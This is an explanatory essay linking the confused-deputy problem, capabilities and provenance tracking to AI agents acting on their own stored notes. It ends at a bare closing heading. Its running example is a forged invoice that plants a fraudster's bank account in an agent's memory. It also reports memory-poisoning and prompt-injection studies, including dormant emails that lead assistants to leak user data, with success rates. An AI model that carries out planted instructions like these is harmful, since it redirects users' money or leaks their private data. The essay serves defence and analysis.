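# The Confused Deputy, Least Privilege and the Authority of an AI Agent's Own Notes

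## What authority can an agent's own notes have?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, such as an email account, a payment service or a file system. Many agents also write notes to themselves and read them back days or weeks later, because the model alone retains nothing between sessions. Some notes restate what the user said, while others restate web pages, emails and tool results whose authors the user has never heard of. A note's authority is what it entitles the agent to do, which is separate from whether the note is accurate. Computer security has dealt since the 1970s with programs that act on data from sources with different levels of authority, so it is a natural place to look for rules about notes.

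### The agent, the harness and the note

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot send an email or open a file. The ordinary software around it, which engineers call the harness, does those things. The harness assembles the text for the model, runs the model, finds any tool call in the output, executes the call and adds the result to the text for the next round. The text the model receives at a given step is its context, and the context window is the limit on its length.

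An agent's context window can fill up, and its sessions end. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes two remedies in its guide for developers. Compaction replaces the contents of a long context with a summary so that the agent can continue. Memory lets the agent write notes to storage outside the context and consult them in later tasks. In both cases, a model condenses a long history of messages and tool results into a short, durable record, a step known as consolidation.

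Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with a fresh context window. The harness then loads instruction files that the user wrote, along with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes that Claude wrote from the user's corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude treats both as context and "not enforced configuration". Text in the context can influence the model but can't stop it, so a user who wants to block an action whatever the model decides has to install a hook, which is code that the harness runs before a tool call.

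The full cycle is to read, consolidate, store, retrieve and act. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain why this cycle undermines the usual safety argument. If an agent forgets everything at the end of a task, its designer needs to check only that the current prompt is clean and that the agent has permission for its current tool calls. Once the agent keeps notes, a clean prompt is much weaker evidence of safety, because the stored notes may already contain something harmful.

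This example of the danger is adapted from *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a protection layer for agent memory. Suppose a fraudster sends the user an invoice in the name of a real supplier that asks for all future payments to go to a new bank account, account X. The agent reads the invoice while sorting the mail and writes the note "pay this supplier at account X". Weeks later, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier. The invoice is no longer in the context, but the harness retrieves the note, and the agent sends the money to account X.

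Four parties are involved. The user owns the money and wants the supplier paid. The agent wrote the note and proposes the payment. The harness stored the note, loaded it and executes the payment. The outside author wrote the invoice and has no authority over the account. (A company that deploys the agent, usually called the operator or developer, may rank above the user, but in this case its interests match the user's.) The case is awkward because the user's request is genuine, the agent has permission to make payments, and the harness executes a kind of call it is meant to execute.

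### How models rank what they read

The harness marks each message it gives the model with a role that records where the message came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists five roles: system for messages from OpenAI, developer for the company building the application, user for the end user, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for the output of programs. The application sets the role, and the model cannot change it. When instructions conflict, the role determines which one takes precedence.

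Developers train models to respect such a ranking. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues found that training a model on examples of ranked instructions made it far more robust than describing the ranking in the system message. *IHEval* (2025), a test of how well models follow the ranking, found that stating the order in the prompt brought no noticeable improvement in GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, both models from 2024. Training has improved since then, but OpenAI still wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not fully reflect the Model Spec. Following the ranking is a learned behavior, so it can fail in a way that a permission check in the harness does not.

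*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an instruction's privilege by how far the system's designer trusts its source, and observes that current work assigns privilege through a few role labels fixed during training. An agent's note fits this scheme badly because it has several sources. The agent writes the note, but a single sentence in it may draw on a user's remark, a line in an invoice and a search result. Neither the four-level ranking in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) nor the five-level ranking in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has a level for notes that the agent wrote in an earlier session.

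| Ranking | Order, highest first | Where a stored note might land |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | root rules, system, developer, user, guidelines; assistant and tool messages carry no authority | assistant or tool message, or user message if the harness loads it there |
| *IHEval* and *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* | system, user, conversation history, tool outputs | history or tool output |
| *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* | platform governance, developer's system prompt, per-user configuration, user message, data and tool outputs | per-user configuration or data |

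The right-hand column is inferred from the definitions. The authority of an agent's notes depends heavily on how the harness's developer chose to load them. If the agent opens its notes with a file tool, the words "pay this supplier at account X" arrive as tool output, which has the lowest rank. But the user role in OpenAI's scheme is also a catch-all for data that the application wants to give the model, and plain, unquoted text placed there has the same rank as the user's own words. In the five-level scheme, a file of remembered preferences closely resembles a per-user configuration, so it could outrank what the user says today.

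OpenAI puts assistant and tool messages in a class called "No Authority" and says the model should not let its own previous messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles. (The August 2026 changes to the Spec listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) do not affect this order.) Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) recognises three principals, or parties on whose behalf Claude acts (Anthropic, operators and users). Security engineers use the word more widely, for any party whose request a program may end up carrying out, which includes the fraudster. Anthropic does not count documents, search results and tool results as coming from principals, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not commands. The same applies to what a subagent returns, even when the subagent is another copy of Claude. A note that Claude fetches from its own storage seems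 to fall in the same class.

A note has no authority by default, but an agent would have no reason to keep notes if they could not influence its actions. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should ignore instructions in such content unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to it. A user who says "pay the supplier as usual" plainly expects the agent to look up what is usual. The rule does not settle whether that user has also delegated the choice of bank account to whatever the notes contain, and the user has probably never thought about it.

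A ranking also settles conflicts between instructions, and the invoice case contains none. The user asks the agent to pay, and the note gives the payment destination. Under the five-level scheme, a lower instruction gives way if it conflicts with a higher one, but the model follows both if they are compatible. A note at the lowest rank could therefore determine where the money goes without overriding any higher instruction.

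Telling the model to use notes as information and never as instructions doesn't help much either. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* argues that no message is inherently one or the other. In its example, a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and the agent reads an email. The same email is only data in one version of the conversation but implies a directive to share the details in the other. The note about the supplier changes in the same way. "The supplier's account is X" is a fact about the supplier when the agent files it, but it determines where the money goes when the user asks for the payment.

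OpenAI says the model should check with the user before any consequential step when the origin of an instruction is unclear. But Hu and colleagues observe that after several rounds of summary, planted text reads like the agent's own notes, so the uncertainty about its origin may not be apparent. They add that the approval prompts in today's products do not track where the details of a tool call came from. The user may well be asked to approve a payment to a familiar supplier, but the prompt will not show that the account number came from a stranger's invoice.

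### True, useful and entitled

People who build agent memory tend to ask whether a note is correct and whether it helps, but not what authority it has. Variations on the invoice case can show that these are three separate questions.

Suppose first that the invoice is genuine and the supplier has changed banks. The note is then true, and paying account X would do no harm. But the agent would still be redirecting the user's money at the request of someone the user never authorised to redirect it, and would be right only by luck. Now suppose that the user dictated the account number and got a digit wrong. The note is false and the money will go to the wrong account, but the agent was authorised to make the payment. The remedy in this case is error checking, because a rule about authority would not have caught the mistake.

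A note can be useful without authorizing the agent to do anything. For example, a note that the supplier's invoices usually arrive in the last week of the month just saves the agent some searching. A note can also remain true and useful after its authority has expired. Ding and colleagues describe a user who states a preference and later retracts it. An agent that recalls the preference perfectly and acts on it would do well on a memory test, but it would still have done something the user told it not to do.

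Where the user's money goes is a decision as well as a question of fact, and the decision belongs to the user even when the agent has the facts right. A bookkeeper who is certain that a supplier has changed banks may still need a manager's signature before changing the payment details, and a firm can require that signature without doubting the bookkeeper's judgement. One could argue that authority is only a stand-in for truth, because the user wants the money to reach the supplier and an agent good enough at spotting forgeries would get it there without a separate notion of entitlement. Better judgement would help the agent reject more forged invoices, and Anthropic gives Claude good advice on what to believe when it says that Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool and should be sceptical of unreliable websites. But the agent would still need the user's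 authority to change where the money goes. Authority is also easier to check in practice, since a harness can record where a piece of text came from but has no general way to check whether the text is true.

Researchers have seldom studied authority in agent memory. Ding and colleagues coded their 435 works by which properties of stored state each one dealt with. They distinguish authority (what permits an item to influence an action) from provenance (where the item came from) and actionability (whether the item is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act). Authority was the rarest property, in 72 works, and mutability (whether and how an item can change) was the most common, in 160. These counts depend on the survey's own coding. Ding and colleagues also consider an innocent explanation, that many agents serve a single user in a setting where everyone trusts everyone,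 so fine-grained permissions would add overhead and remove little risk. They reply that the gap matters wherever state is both lasting and consequential. Supplier bank details are both, and the invoice can do its damage even when the agent has only one user and one inbox.

### Influence and disclosure

Security engineers distinguish integrity, which concerns who may influence data and, through it, actions, from confidentiality, which concerns who may learn the data. The forged invoice is entirely an integrity problem. The fraudster supplied account X and already knows it, so encrypting the agent's notes would keep snoopers from reading them but would not prevent the fraud.

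Confidentiality and integrity vary independently. Salary figures that the user dictated are secret, and the user vouches for them. A price list that a supplier sent in confidence is also secret, but nobody on the user's side has vouched for it. A system therefore has to restrict where data may go, to protect confidentiality, and what may act on it, to protect integrity. An attack can still use a failure of one to cause a failure of the other. In the email example from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, a message from outside gains influence that it should not have, and project details leave the organisation as a result. A defence that limits influence may prevent that particular leak without promising secrecy in general. Hu and colleagues say their own design limits what stored content may justify, but does not guarantee that derived notes are correct or that readable notes stay private.

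In the invoice case, a program with permissions uses them on behalf of somebody who has none. Operating-system security researchers encountered this problem long before language models existed. They call such a program a confused deputy, and they use integrity labels to track how far a system should trust each piece of data. Both ideas were developed for fixed programs, which copy and compare data but do not read an invoice and write down their interpretation of it. What should the note about account X be allowed to cause when the user finally asks for the supplier to be paid, and do the older ideas answer that question?

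## What is a confused deputy, and how do capabilities prevent one?

In computer security, a deputy is a program that holds permissions from more than one party. It becomes a confused deputy when it uses one party's permissions to serve another party's request. The first published case appears in Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short article about a compiler that destroyed its owner's billing records. Hardy traced the loss to the way the operating system granted permissions and argued for a different kind of permission, called a capability. Capabilities would have saved the billing records, but security researchers still disagree about how many similar attacks capabilities stop.

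### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy called his story nearly true, with inessential details changed. It took place around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers compiled their programs with a Fortran compiler in a system directory called SYSX. A customer could also name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to.

The engineers later wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they changed the compiler to record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To let the compiler write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its own directory. SYSX also held BILL, the file with the company's billing information.

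One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The compiler had a home files license and BILL was in its home directory, so the operating system opened the file. The compiler then wrote debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any file in SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name yet when the programmer wrote the debugging code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse only BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the engineers would have to revise the compiler whenever they added another.

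They could also have narrowed the license so that the compiler could write only to STAT. This would have followed the principle of least privilege, that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. The change would have protected BILL, but a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy warns readers looking for another solution that STAT needs protection too. The capability researcher Alan Karp takes a similar view in Mark Miller's 2026 thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*. He writes that least privilege solves other problems and has nothing to do with this one.

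Checking names fails because a name doesn't indicate who may use it. A customer and a Tymshare administrator can type the same characters, but the compiler should accept them only from the administrator.

### Two authorities and two hats

The debugging code was correct when the programmer wrote it. It became wrong when the engineers added the license for an unrelated purpose. They could have noticed this only by examining every place where the compiler wrote a file.

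According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. The customer lent it authority by running it, and Tymshare gave it the license. It should have used the license to write statistics and the customer's authority to write debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one a request relied on.

Tymshare's first remedy was a "switch hats" system call, a request to the operating system that let a program select one of its two authorities before opening a file. With the customer's authority selected, the request to open BILL would fail, as it should.

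That fixed the compiler, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two authorities. Permission to use things other than files worked through separate mechanisms, and the engineers could not confine their changes to one part of the system. The rules for opening a file were already growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each clause that permitted something new created security holes in previously secure programs, while each restriction broke legitimate programs.

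### Ambient authority and forged web requests

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a door that has no key and opens when the right person walks up. A Unix program opens files this way. It gives the file's name but no credential, and whether the request succeeds depends on whose identity the program is running under.

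Web browsers also rely on ambient authority. When a user logs in to a website, the site usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to that site. But the browser also displays pages from other sites the user visits and sends the requests those pages specify.

Suppose a user logs in to a stockbroker's website and then opens a page from a malicious site. The page makes the browser send the broker an order to sell the user's shares. The browser attaches the user's cookie, so the broker's server cannot distinguish the order from one the user placed. In this attack, called cross-site request forgery, the browser is a confused deputy because it uses the user's authority to carry out the malicious site's instructions.

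The attacker does not need to see the cookie or the broker's reply. Barth (2010) therefore defines the attack as disrupting the integrity of the user's session by injecting requests through the browser. The technical standard for cookies, Barth's *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (2011), covers this weakness in its security considerations, in a section on ambient authority.

The most popular countermeasure is to put an unguessable secret in the broker's own order form. The server rejects any order without the secret, which the malicious page cannot supply. Tyler Close, in Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, explains that the secret makes the authority explicit, because whoever makes the request now has to provide it. He recommends putting such secrets in web addresses too, so that an attacker cannot load a page with dangerous buttons and trick the user into clicking on it.

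### How a capability combines a name with a permission

A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. Under Hardy's remedy, the engineers would give the compiler a capability to STAT, and the customer would supply a second, to the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler would use the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output, without needing to know the name of either file.

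A customer who has no capability to BILL cannot pass one to the compiler, and typing the file's name does not create one. STAT is also safe. The compiler holds a capability to it but writes debugging output only through the one the customer supplied.

A Unix file descriptor, a number that stands for a file the system has already opened, is close to a capability. A process cannot gain access to a new file by guessing a number. University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, use file descriptors to fix the compiler. A separate launcher program with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher has only the customer's permissions, it cannot open the billing file, so it has no descriptor for that file to pass on.

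Hardy had feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage. He reports that the systems his company built with them were usually smaller than comparable ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. He is describing his own company's product, KeyKOS, and gives no measurements.

### A formal definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, defines a privilege as a pair (o, r), which is an operation o on a resource r. Priv(p) is the set of privileges that a principal p holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) that meet four conditions:

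1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it.
3. U sends a request to D.
4. As a consequence of the request, D executes (o, r).

In the Tymshare case, o was writing and r was the file BILL. The customer did not have permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did, and the customer's request caused the compiler to write to it.

Read literally, the conditions also cover some of the compiler's proper work. Customers could not write to STAT directly either, yet every compile request caused the compiler to write to it. Gallo allows for this by letting privileges describe what a principal may cause, as well as what it may do directly. A customer could then be allowed to cause a new entry in STAT but not to replace its contents. But someone has to decide in advance which effects each party may cause, and the definition does not help with that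 decision.

### Access lists against capabilities

Most operating systems use access control lists. Each file has a list of the users who may read or write it, and the system checks the list when a program requests access. Textbooks often present access lists and capabilities as two views of one table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. An access list is a column and one program's capabilities are a row, so the two seem to carry the same information.

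Miller and colleagues reply that the table leaves out how programs refer to files and how permissions change over time. An access list stays with the file, so a program needs a separate name to refer to the file. A customer can therefore give the compiler a file's name without conveying whether the customer has permission to use that file. A capability both refers to the file and grants permission to use it, so the two cannot be separated. They call this property "no designation without authority" and argue that no access-list system can have it.

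In *ACLs Don't* (2009), Close argues more broadly that access lists cannot give correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because the system loses necessary information as messages pass between them. At Tymshare, the operating system could identify the compiler as the program requesting BILL, but had no record that a customer had chosen the file. Hardy's hat-switching call is a partial counterexample, since it gave the right answer for the compiler. The objection to it was that every new kind of authority required more work, and a programmer had to select the right hat each time.

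The dispute had practical consequences in December 2009, when a web standards group was discussing whether browsers should attach credentials automatically to requests between sites. Miller argued that access lists had no defence left in the scientific literature. Stachowiak (2009), an Apple engineer, answered that the papers Miller cited mostly rebutted alleged flaws in capability systems, and did not show that the science of designing secure systems was settled. He wanted the group to analyse concrete protocols. His criticism of Miller's general claim is fair, but it does not affect the narrower argument about the compiler, which depends only on whether the customer's permission is passed with the file name.

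Close (2009) promoted a browser request that carried no automatic credentials. Another group member objected that developers would write a library to add a security token to every request, bringing the problem back. Close agreed that poor design could do this. His draft warned designers against permissions such as "apply delete permission to any identifier in this request" and instead recommended permission to delete one specific resource.

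A program can make the same mistake with real capabilities. In Karp's 2026 thread *Confused deputy*, William Leslie points out that a deputy can keep its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. Suppose the compiler stores its capabilities to STAT and BILL under the words "stat" and "bill", and sends debugging output to whichever one the customer names. The customer again supplies only a name, which the compiler uses with its own authority. Miller replies that a deputy is safe if it refers to resources only through capabilities, but that this is a severe restriction and many normal deputies do not meet it. He thinks most of them are still not vulnerable, though this argument cannot prove it.

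Gallo adds that a capability sent with a request ties authority to that request, but the tie is lost if the deputy keeps the capability and later uses it for someone else. Gallo therefore proposes linking each step of a computation to the step that caused it and never letting authority grow along the chain. If Cᵢ is the set of privileges at step i, then Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, so no later step can use a privilege that was absent at the start. The paper leaves the mechanism for proving the links to a companion design.

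### Steering a deputy with a value

Capabilities control which file a deputy can write to, but not what it writes there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that this leaves room for an attack. They built a small model programming language in which every memory cell has an owner. Principals have ranks, and code may write to a cell only if it runs for a principal that ranks at least as high as the cell's owner. One version of the language checks this when code writes to a cell, like an access list. Another version stops code from obtaining a capability that it isn't allowed to use.

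They then defined what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks. For every cell that the attacker is interested in, at least one of two statements must be true:

- The cell ends up with the same value whatever code the attacker runs.
- The attacker could have written the final value to the cell directly.

A deputy might hold a capability to cell B and do nothing except copy the contents of cell A into it. An attacker is allowed to write to A but not to B. Whatever the attacker puts in A ends up in B, so the attacker controls a value they could not have written directly. But the attacker never named B, and the deputy used its capability for exactly the purpose it was given. A web server that copies hostile input into a trusted database has the same weakness.

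An attacker can influence what the deputy writes even if the deputy copies nothing. Suppose the deputy writes 41 to B if A contains "true", and 42 otherwise. Both numbers come from the deputy's own code, but the attacker still chooses between them. In another example, the deputy finds a capability already stored in memory and uses it to write the attacker's value to a protected cell.

In the model, capabilities stop every attack if neither the deputy's code nor the initial memory contains a capability to a protected cell that the attacker is interested in. Rajani and colleagues admit that such restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Unless the engineers specifically exempt the code that writes the statistics, Hardy's own remedy violates these restrictions, because it gives the compiler a capability to STAT.

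Their alternative is to track provenance, which here means whose data influenced each value. The system labels each value with the rank of the lowest-ranked source the program read to compute it. Before a write, it compares that label with the rank of the destination's owner. The 42 that came from cell A carries the attacker's low rank, so the system refuses to write it to B. A simple version tracks only direct influence, such as copying, so it can miss the attack that works through the choice between 41 and 42. A full version also tracks whose data influenced which branch of the program runs. Rajani and colleagues prove that the full version prevents every attack that fits their definition, for any program and any initial memory.

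| Program | Access control | Capabilities | Direct influence tracked | All influence tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker chooses the output file | allows attack | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Deputy copies the attacker's value | allows attack | no guarantee | blocks | blocks |
| Attacker's value selects a branch | allows attack | no guarantee | no guarantee | blocks |
| Deputy finds a protected capability in memory | allows attack | no guarantee | blocks | blocks |
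| Harmless program branches on lower-ranked data | allows | allows | allows | blocks |

In the last row, full tracking stops a program that involves no attacker, because lower-ranked data affects a higher-ranked cell. Full tracking also runs much less efficiently than the simple version.

Some capability researchers would not call the copying program a confused deputy. Karp defines one as a program that uses its permissions on a resource that somebody else designated, and here the deputy's own code designates B. Rajani and colleagues, however, count the attacker's influence over the value as an implicit designation. Gallo's conditions do not clearly cover the case, because the deputy writes to B whatever the attacker does, and a privilege (o, r) does not include the value written. Whether capabilities "solve" the confused deputy problem depends on the definition, but the attacker's number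 ends up in B under any of them.

Sometimes a customer should influence a protected file, as when a bill depends on the size of the customer's program. Strict provenance tracking would prevent the compiler from recording that bill. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark code as endorsed, meaning it acts on another party's data on purpose. The system then skips the provenance check for that code, and the proof of safety no longer covers it. If the billing code calculates the wrong amount from a hostile input, provenance tracking will not catch the error.

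## Is an agent that acts on its own notes a confused deputy?

In both the forged invoice case and the Tymshare case, the harm came from a program using one party's authority on an object that somebody else had chosen. But the customer who started the program at Tymshare was also the one who misused it, while the user who starts the invoice payment is the victim.

### Hardy's parts in the invoice case

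| Part | Tymshare compiler | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | the compiler | the agent (the model proposes the payment, the harness executes it) |
| Invoker | the customer | the user |
| Who chose the object | the customer | the fraudster |
| Designated object | the billing file, BILL | bank account X |
| Authority the deputy used | Tymshare's license | the user's permission to make payments |
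| Authority it should have used | the customer's | the fraudster's, which is none |
| Loss | Tymshare's records | the user's money |

The deputy, the object and the loss match well across the two cases, and in both, the party whose authority the deputy used bears the loss. The invoker matches badly, because the customer both ran the program and named the object, while in the invoice case two different people do those things.

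Hardy blamed a compiler that held authority from two sources, but the fraudster gives the agent no authority. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), a paper on attacks through content that agents read, describes outsiders as having limited authority. A web page's author may decide what the page contains, and a memory source may contribute records, but neither may redefine the user's task. The sender of an invoice may likewise ask for money but may not decide where the user's money goes. If the agent had Tymshare's hat-switching call and used it correctly, it would request the payment on the fraudster's authority, and the request would fail.

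Choosing the right authority would be harder for the agent than it was for the compiler. Tymshare's programmers knew which authority each kind of output required. The agent has only a note that reads "pay this supplier at account X", and the wording doesn't indicate which authority to use.

### What changes when the request becomes a note

By Waterken's standard, the agent can be a confused deputy even though the fraudster never runs it, which seems a large departure from Hardy's story. Waterken treats a victim's browser as a confused deputy, although the attacker who wrote the malicious web page never uses that browser either.

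The delay is a more serious difference. A browser can send the forged request as soon as the page loads, whereas the agent pays weeks after it read the invoice. Gallo's model allows such gaps, even when one step finishes before the program that will perform the next step exists. However, it requires that authority not grow and that a verifiable link connect the two steps, and an ordinary note has no such link.

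The model restricts authority within a chain of steps, but Gallo concedes that it doesn't govern when a program may start a new chain with its own privileges. A manipulated program could therefore treat an action caused by an outsider's request as one it started itself, without breaking the rule against growing authority. An agent that acts on its own note is in much the same position. Rewriting can hide where the account number came from, so by the time of the payment it looks like something the agent worked out for itself.

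The note is also written in prose. The Tymshare customer could choose only which file the compiler wrote to, because the compiler's code fixed the action. A note can also influence which action the agent takes. After retrieving a note about a supplier's new bank, an agent might pay account X, update the user's address book or email a colleague about the change. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of web content that makes agents leak data, observes that the attacker therefore doesn't need to know the agent's tools or their parameters.

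*Silent Egress* also distinguishes traditional cases, where it is unclear which principal the deputy is serving, from agent cases, where it is unclear what the principal intended. The invoice case involves both. The user wants the supplier paid but may never have meant the agent to take bank details from its notes, and those details came from someone else entirely.

### The strict definition

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses "confused deputy" only for a narrower case. It represents permissions as a graph R, in which an edge (a, b) means that a may access or influence b. A confused deputy attack occurs when an authenticated user makes a request for which (user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R. In the paper's example, an employee who may not read the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent, which may read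 it, answers.

The Tymshare customer fits this definition, but the invoice does not, because the user who asks for the payment is allowed to make it. An obvious remedy for the salary case is to make the agent act with the employee's permissions instead of its own, but this would not stop the invoice fraud, because the user's permissions are the ones the fraudster needs.

Siu and colleagues treat memory poisoning as a separate attack from the confused deputy, but one incident can be both. In one of their examples, a malicious document leads an agent to store a note that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights to all databases. Alice later asks for data she isn't allowed to see, and the agent fetches it. If the agent itself has access to the data, the note has made it a confused deputy in the strict sense.

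Another candidate is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads while working for the user. Siu and colleagues require that the instruction come from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action not serve the user's objective. The second condition prevents false alarms. An instruction on a recipe website to bake at 350°F also comes from an unauthenticated source, but a user who asked the agent to follow the recipe wants it to comply.

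That condition makes the invoice hard to classify. An all-knowing judge would say that paying account X does not serve the objective of paying the supplier, but one who saw only the request, the note and the proposed payment might well say that it does.

The framework is inconsistent on exactly this kind of case. Siu and colleagues describe a recipe website whose text leads a shopping agent to use a particular payment method. They call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's objective, because only the user may choose how to pay. But their formula for a secure action accepts a source s if

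s ∈ S_auth or H_a = 1,

where S_auth is the set of authenticated sources and H_a = 1 means that the action serves the objective. The formula separately requires H_a = 1 for every secure action, so the source test can never fail on its own. The payment method would pass it, and so would account X if the judge thought that the payment served the objective. A further test, of whether data may flow from its source to its destination, could still catch both, but only if the permission graph bars outside content from influencing payments.

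### The broad use

Other writers apply the term whenever untrusted content influences how an agent uses its permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls indirect injection "a mechanism of confused-deputy escalation". *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) says only that the attack closely resembles the classic problem. This use easily covers the invoice. It also draws attention to what a text can cause, which is useful here because the note about account X doesn't look malicious.

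*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) applies the broad sense of "confused deputy" to a case very like the invoice. It audits the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent may call, but by default none checked whether the values in a call, such as the account number, were authorised.

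To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the default code executed it against a simulated payment service. This test did not measure how often a model makes such a call. In a separate simulation of email fraud, two low-cost models each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials. A program that checked the account against the operator's list of verified accounts blocked every attempt.

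The list works only if no entry comes from a model's output, even indirectly. An agent that compiled its list of trusted payees from its own notes would break this rule, because the fraudster could get account X onto the list by sending an invoice.

The drawback of the broad use is that it makes "confused deputy" almost a synonym for indirect prompt injection. Hardy complained more specifically that the compiler received a file's name separately from any permission to use the file. His complaint also applies to the invoice, since the account number reaches the agent without any authority to pay that account.

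### The Trojan horse

Hardy briefly mentions a "companion problem": a program runs with the authority of the customer who runs it, and a Trojan horse exploits that authority. The *trojan horse* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines one as an apparently useful program with a hidden, potentially malicious function, which sometimes exploits the legitimate authorisations of whoever invokes it. A Trojan horse turns its invoker's authority against the invoker, whereas a confused deputy is an honest program that its invoker may misuse.

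By that measure, the invoice is closer to a Trojan horse, because the user invokes the agent and loses the money. But the malicious part is a sentence in the agent's storage, not the agent's software. Some stored sentences do behave like small programs, specifying an action to take when a condition is met. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) accordingly classifies stored injections as a form of malware that persists between sessions. The security organisation OWASP (2025) also separates the problems, with one entry for identity and privilege abuse and another for memory and context poisoning among its ten main risks for agents.

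The only thing wrong with the note about the supplier is who provided the number. Unlike typical malware, the note doesn't hide what it is for, so scanning the agent's storage for concealed commands would probably miss it.

"Confused deputy" in its broad sense is the best of the three labels for the invoice case, as long as it keeps Hardy's point about names and permissions. The strict definition leads to a remedy that doesn't work here, and calling the case a Trojan horse encourages people to look for hostile code that isn't there.

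### Evidence that the influence lasts

The delay would matter little if planted text lost its effect after a few sessions. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using a simulated email assistant. They named the attack after the Trojan horse and the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and they describe the underlying weakness as a confused deputy.

In their threat model, the user is honest and the attacker can only send email. The attacker knows how the assistant and its memory work but cannot write to the memory directly. The assistant reads a hostile email, and some of the email's content enters memory. Nothing visible happens until a later session, when the user discusses finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents. The attack succeeds if the assistant then emails the user's information to the attacker.

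Piet and colleagues tested four kinds of memory. The first was an explicit list that the assistant maintained itself. The second was Mem0, a widely used memory product, which had a separate model extract facts from each conversation. The third searched stored pieces of past conversations, and the fourth kept as much recent history as would fit in the context window. The researchers used an automated search to tune the hostile email for each combination of topic and memory system, then tried it on four unseen cases per topic. The rates below are for attacks that lay dormant through 100 ordinary sessions. Task success is the average over seven kinds of legitimate work.

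| Memory system | Attack success, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5-mini | Task success, Gemini, no defence | Task success, Gemini, strictest defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 74% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 94% | 65% |
| Search over past conversations | 85% | 80% | 99% | 71% |
| Recent history in context | 100% | 60% | 86% | 57% |

Without persistent memory, the rates were 5% for Gemini and zero for GPT-5-mini. Attacks tuned on GPT-5-mini also worked on the larger GPT-5 without further adjustment. They succeeded 70% of the time against search over past conversations and 35% of the time against recent history, but 5% or less against the other two systems.

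The strictest defence stops the assistant from sending any email in a session where it has read the inbox or retrieved a memory created in such a session. This reduced attack success to zero for both models and every memory system. It also prevented users from reading an email and then replying to it through the assistant, which is much of what people want from one.

Milder defences reduced task success less, but they let attacks through or impaired particular tasks. With search over past conversations, cutting stored pieces to 80 characters kept Gemini's average task success at 89% but let 30% of attacks through. Storing only the user's own messages kept the same average and let only 5% of attacks through, but success on tasks that required recalling the assistant's earlier answers fell from 95% to 25%.

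These rates come from a determined attacker with detailed knowledge of the system, and they varied widely when Piet and colleagues shuffled the order of the 100 ordinary conversations. The experiment tested an attack that leaks information, not one that redirects a payment with a plain false statement, as the forged invoice does. It does show that text from a stranger can enter an agent's memory through normal use and still control a tool call 100 sessions later.

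### Does Hardy's cure work on a confusable model?

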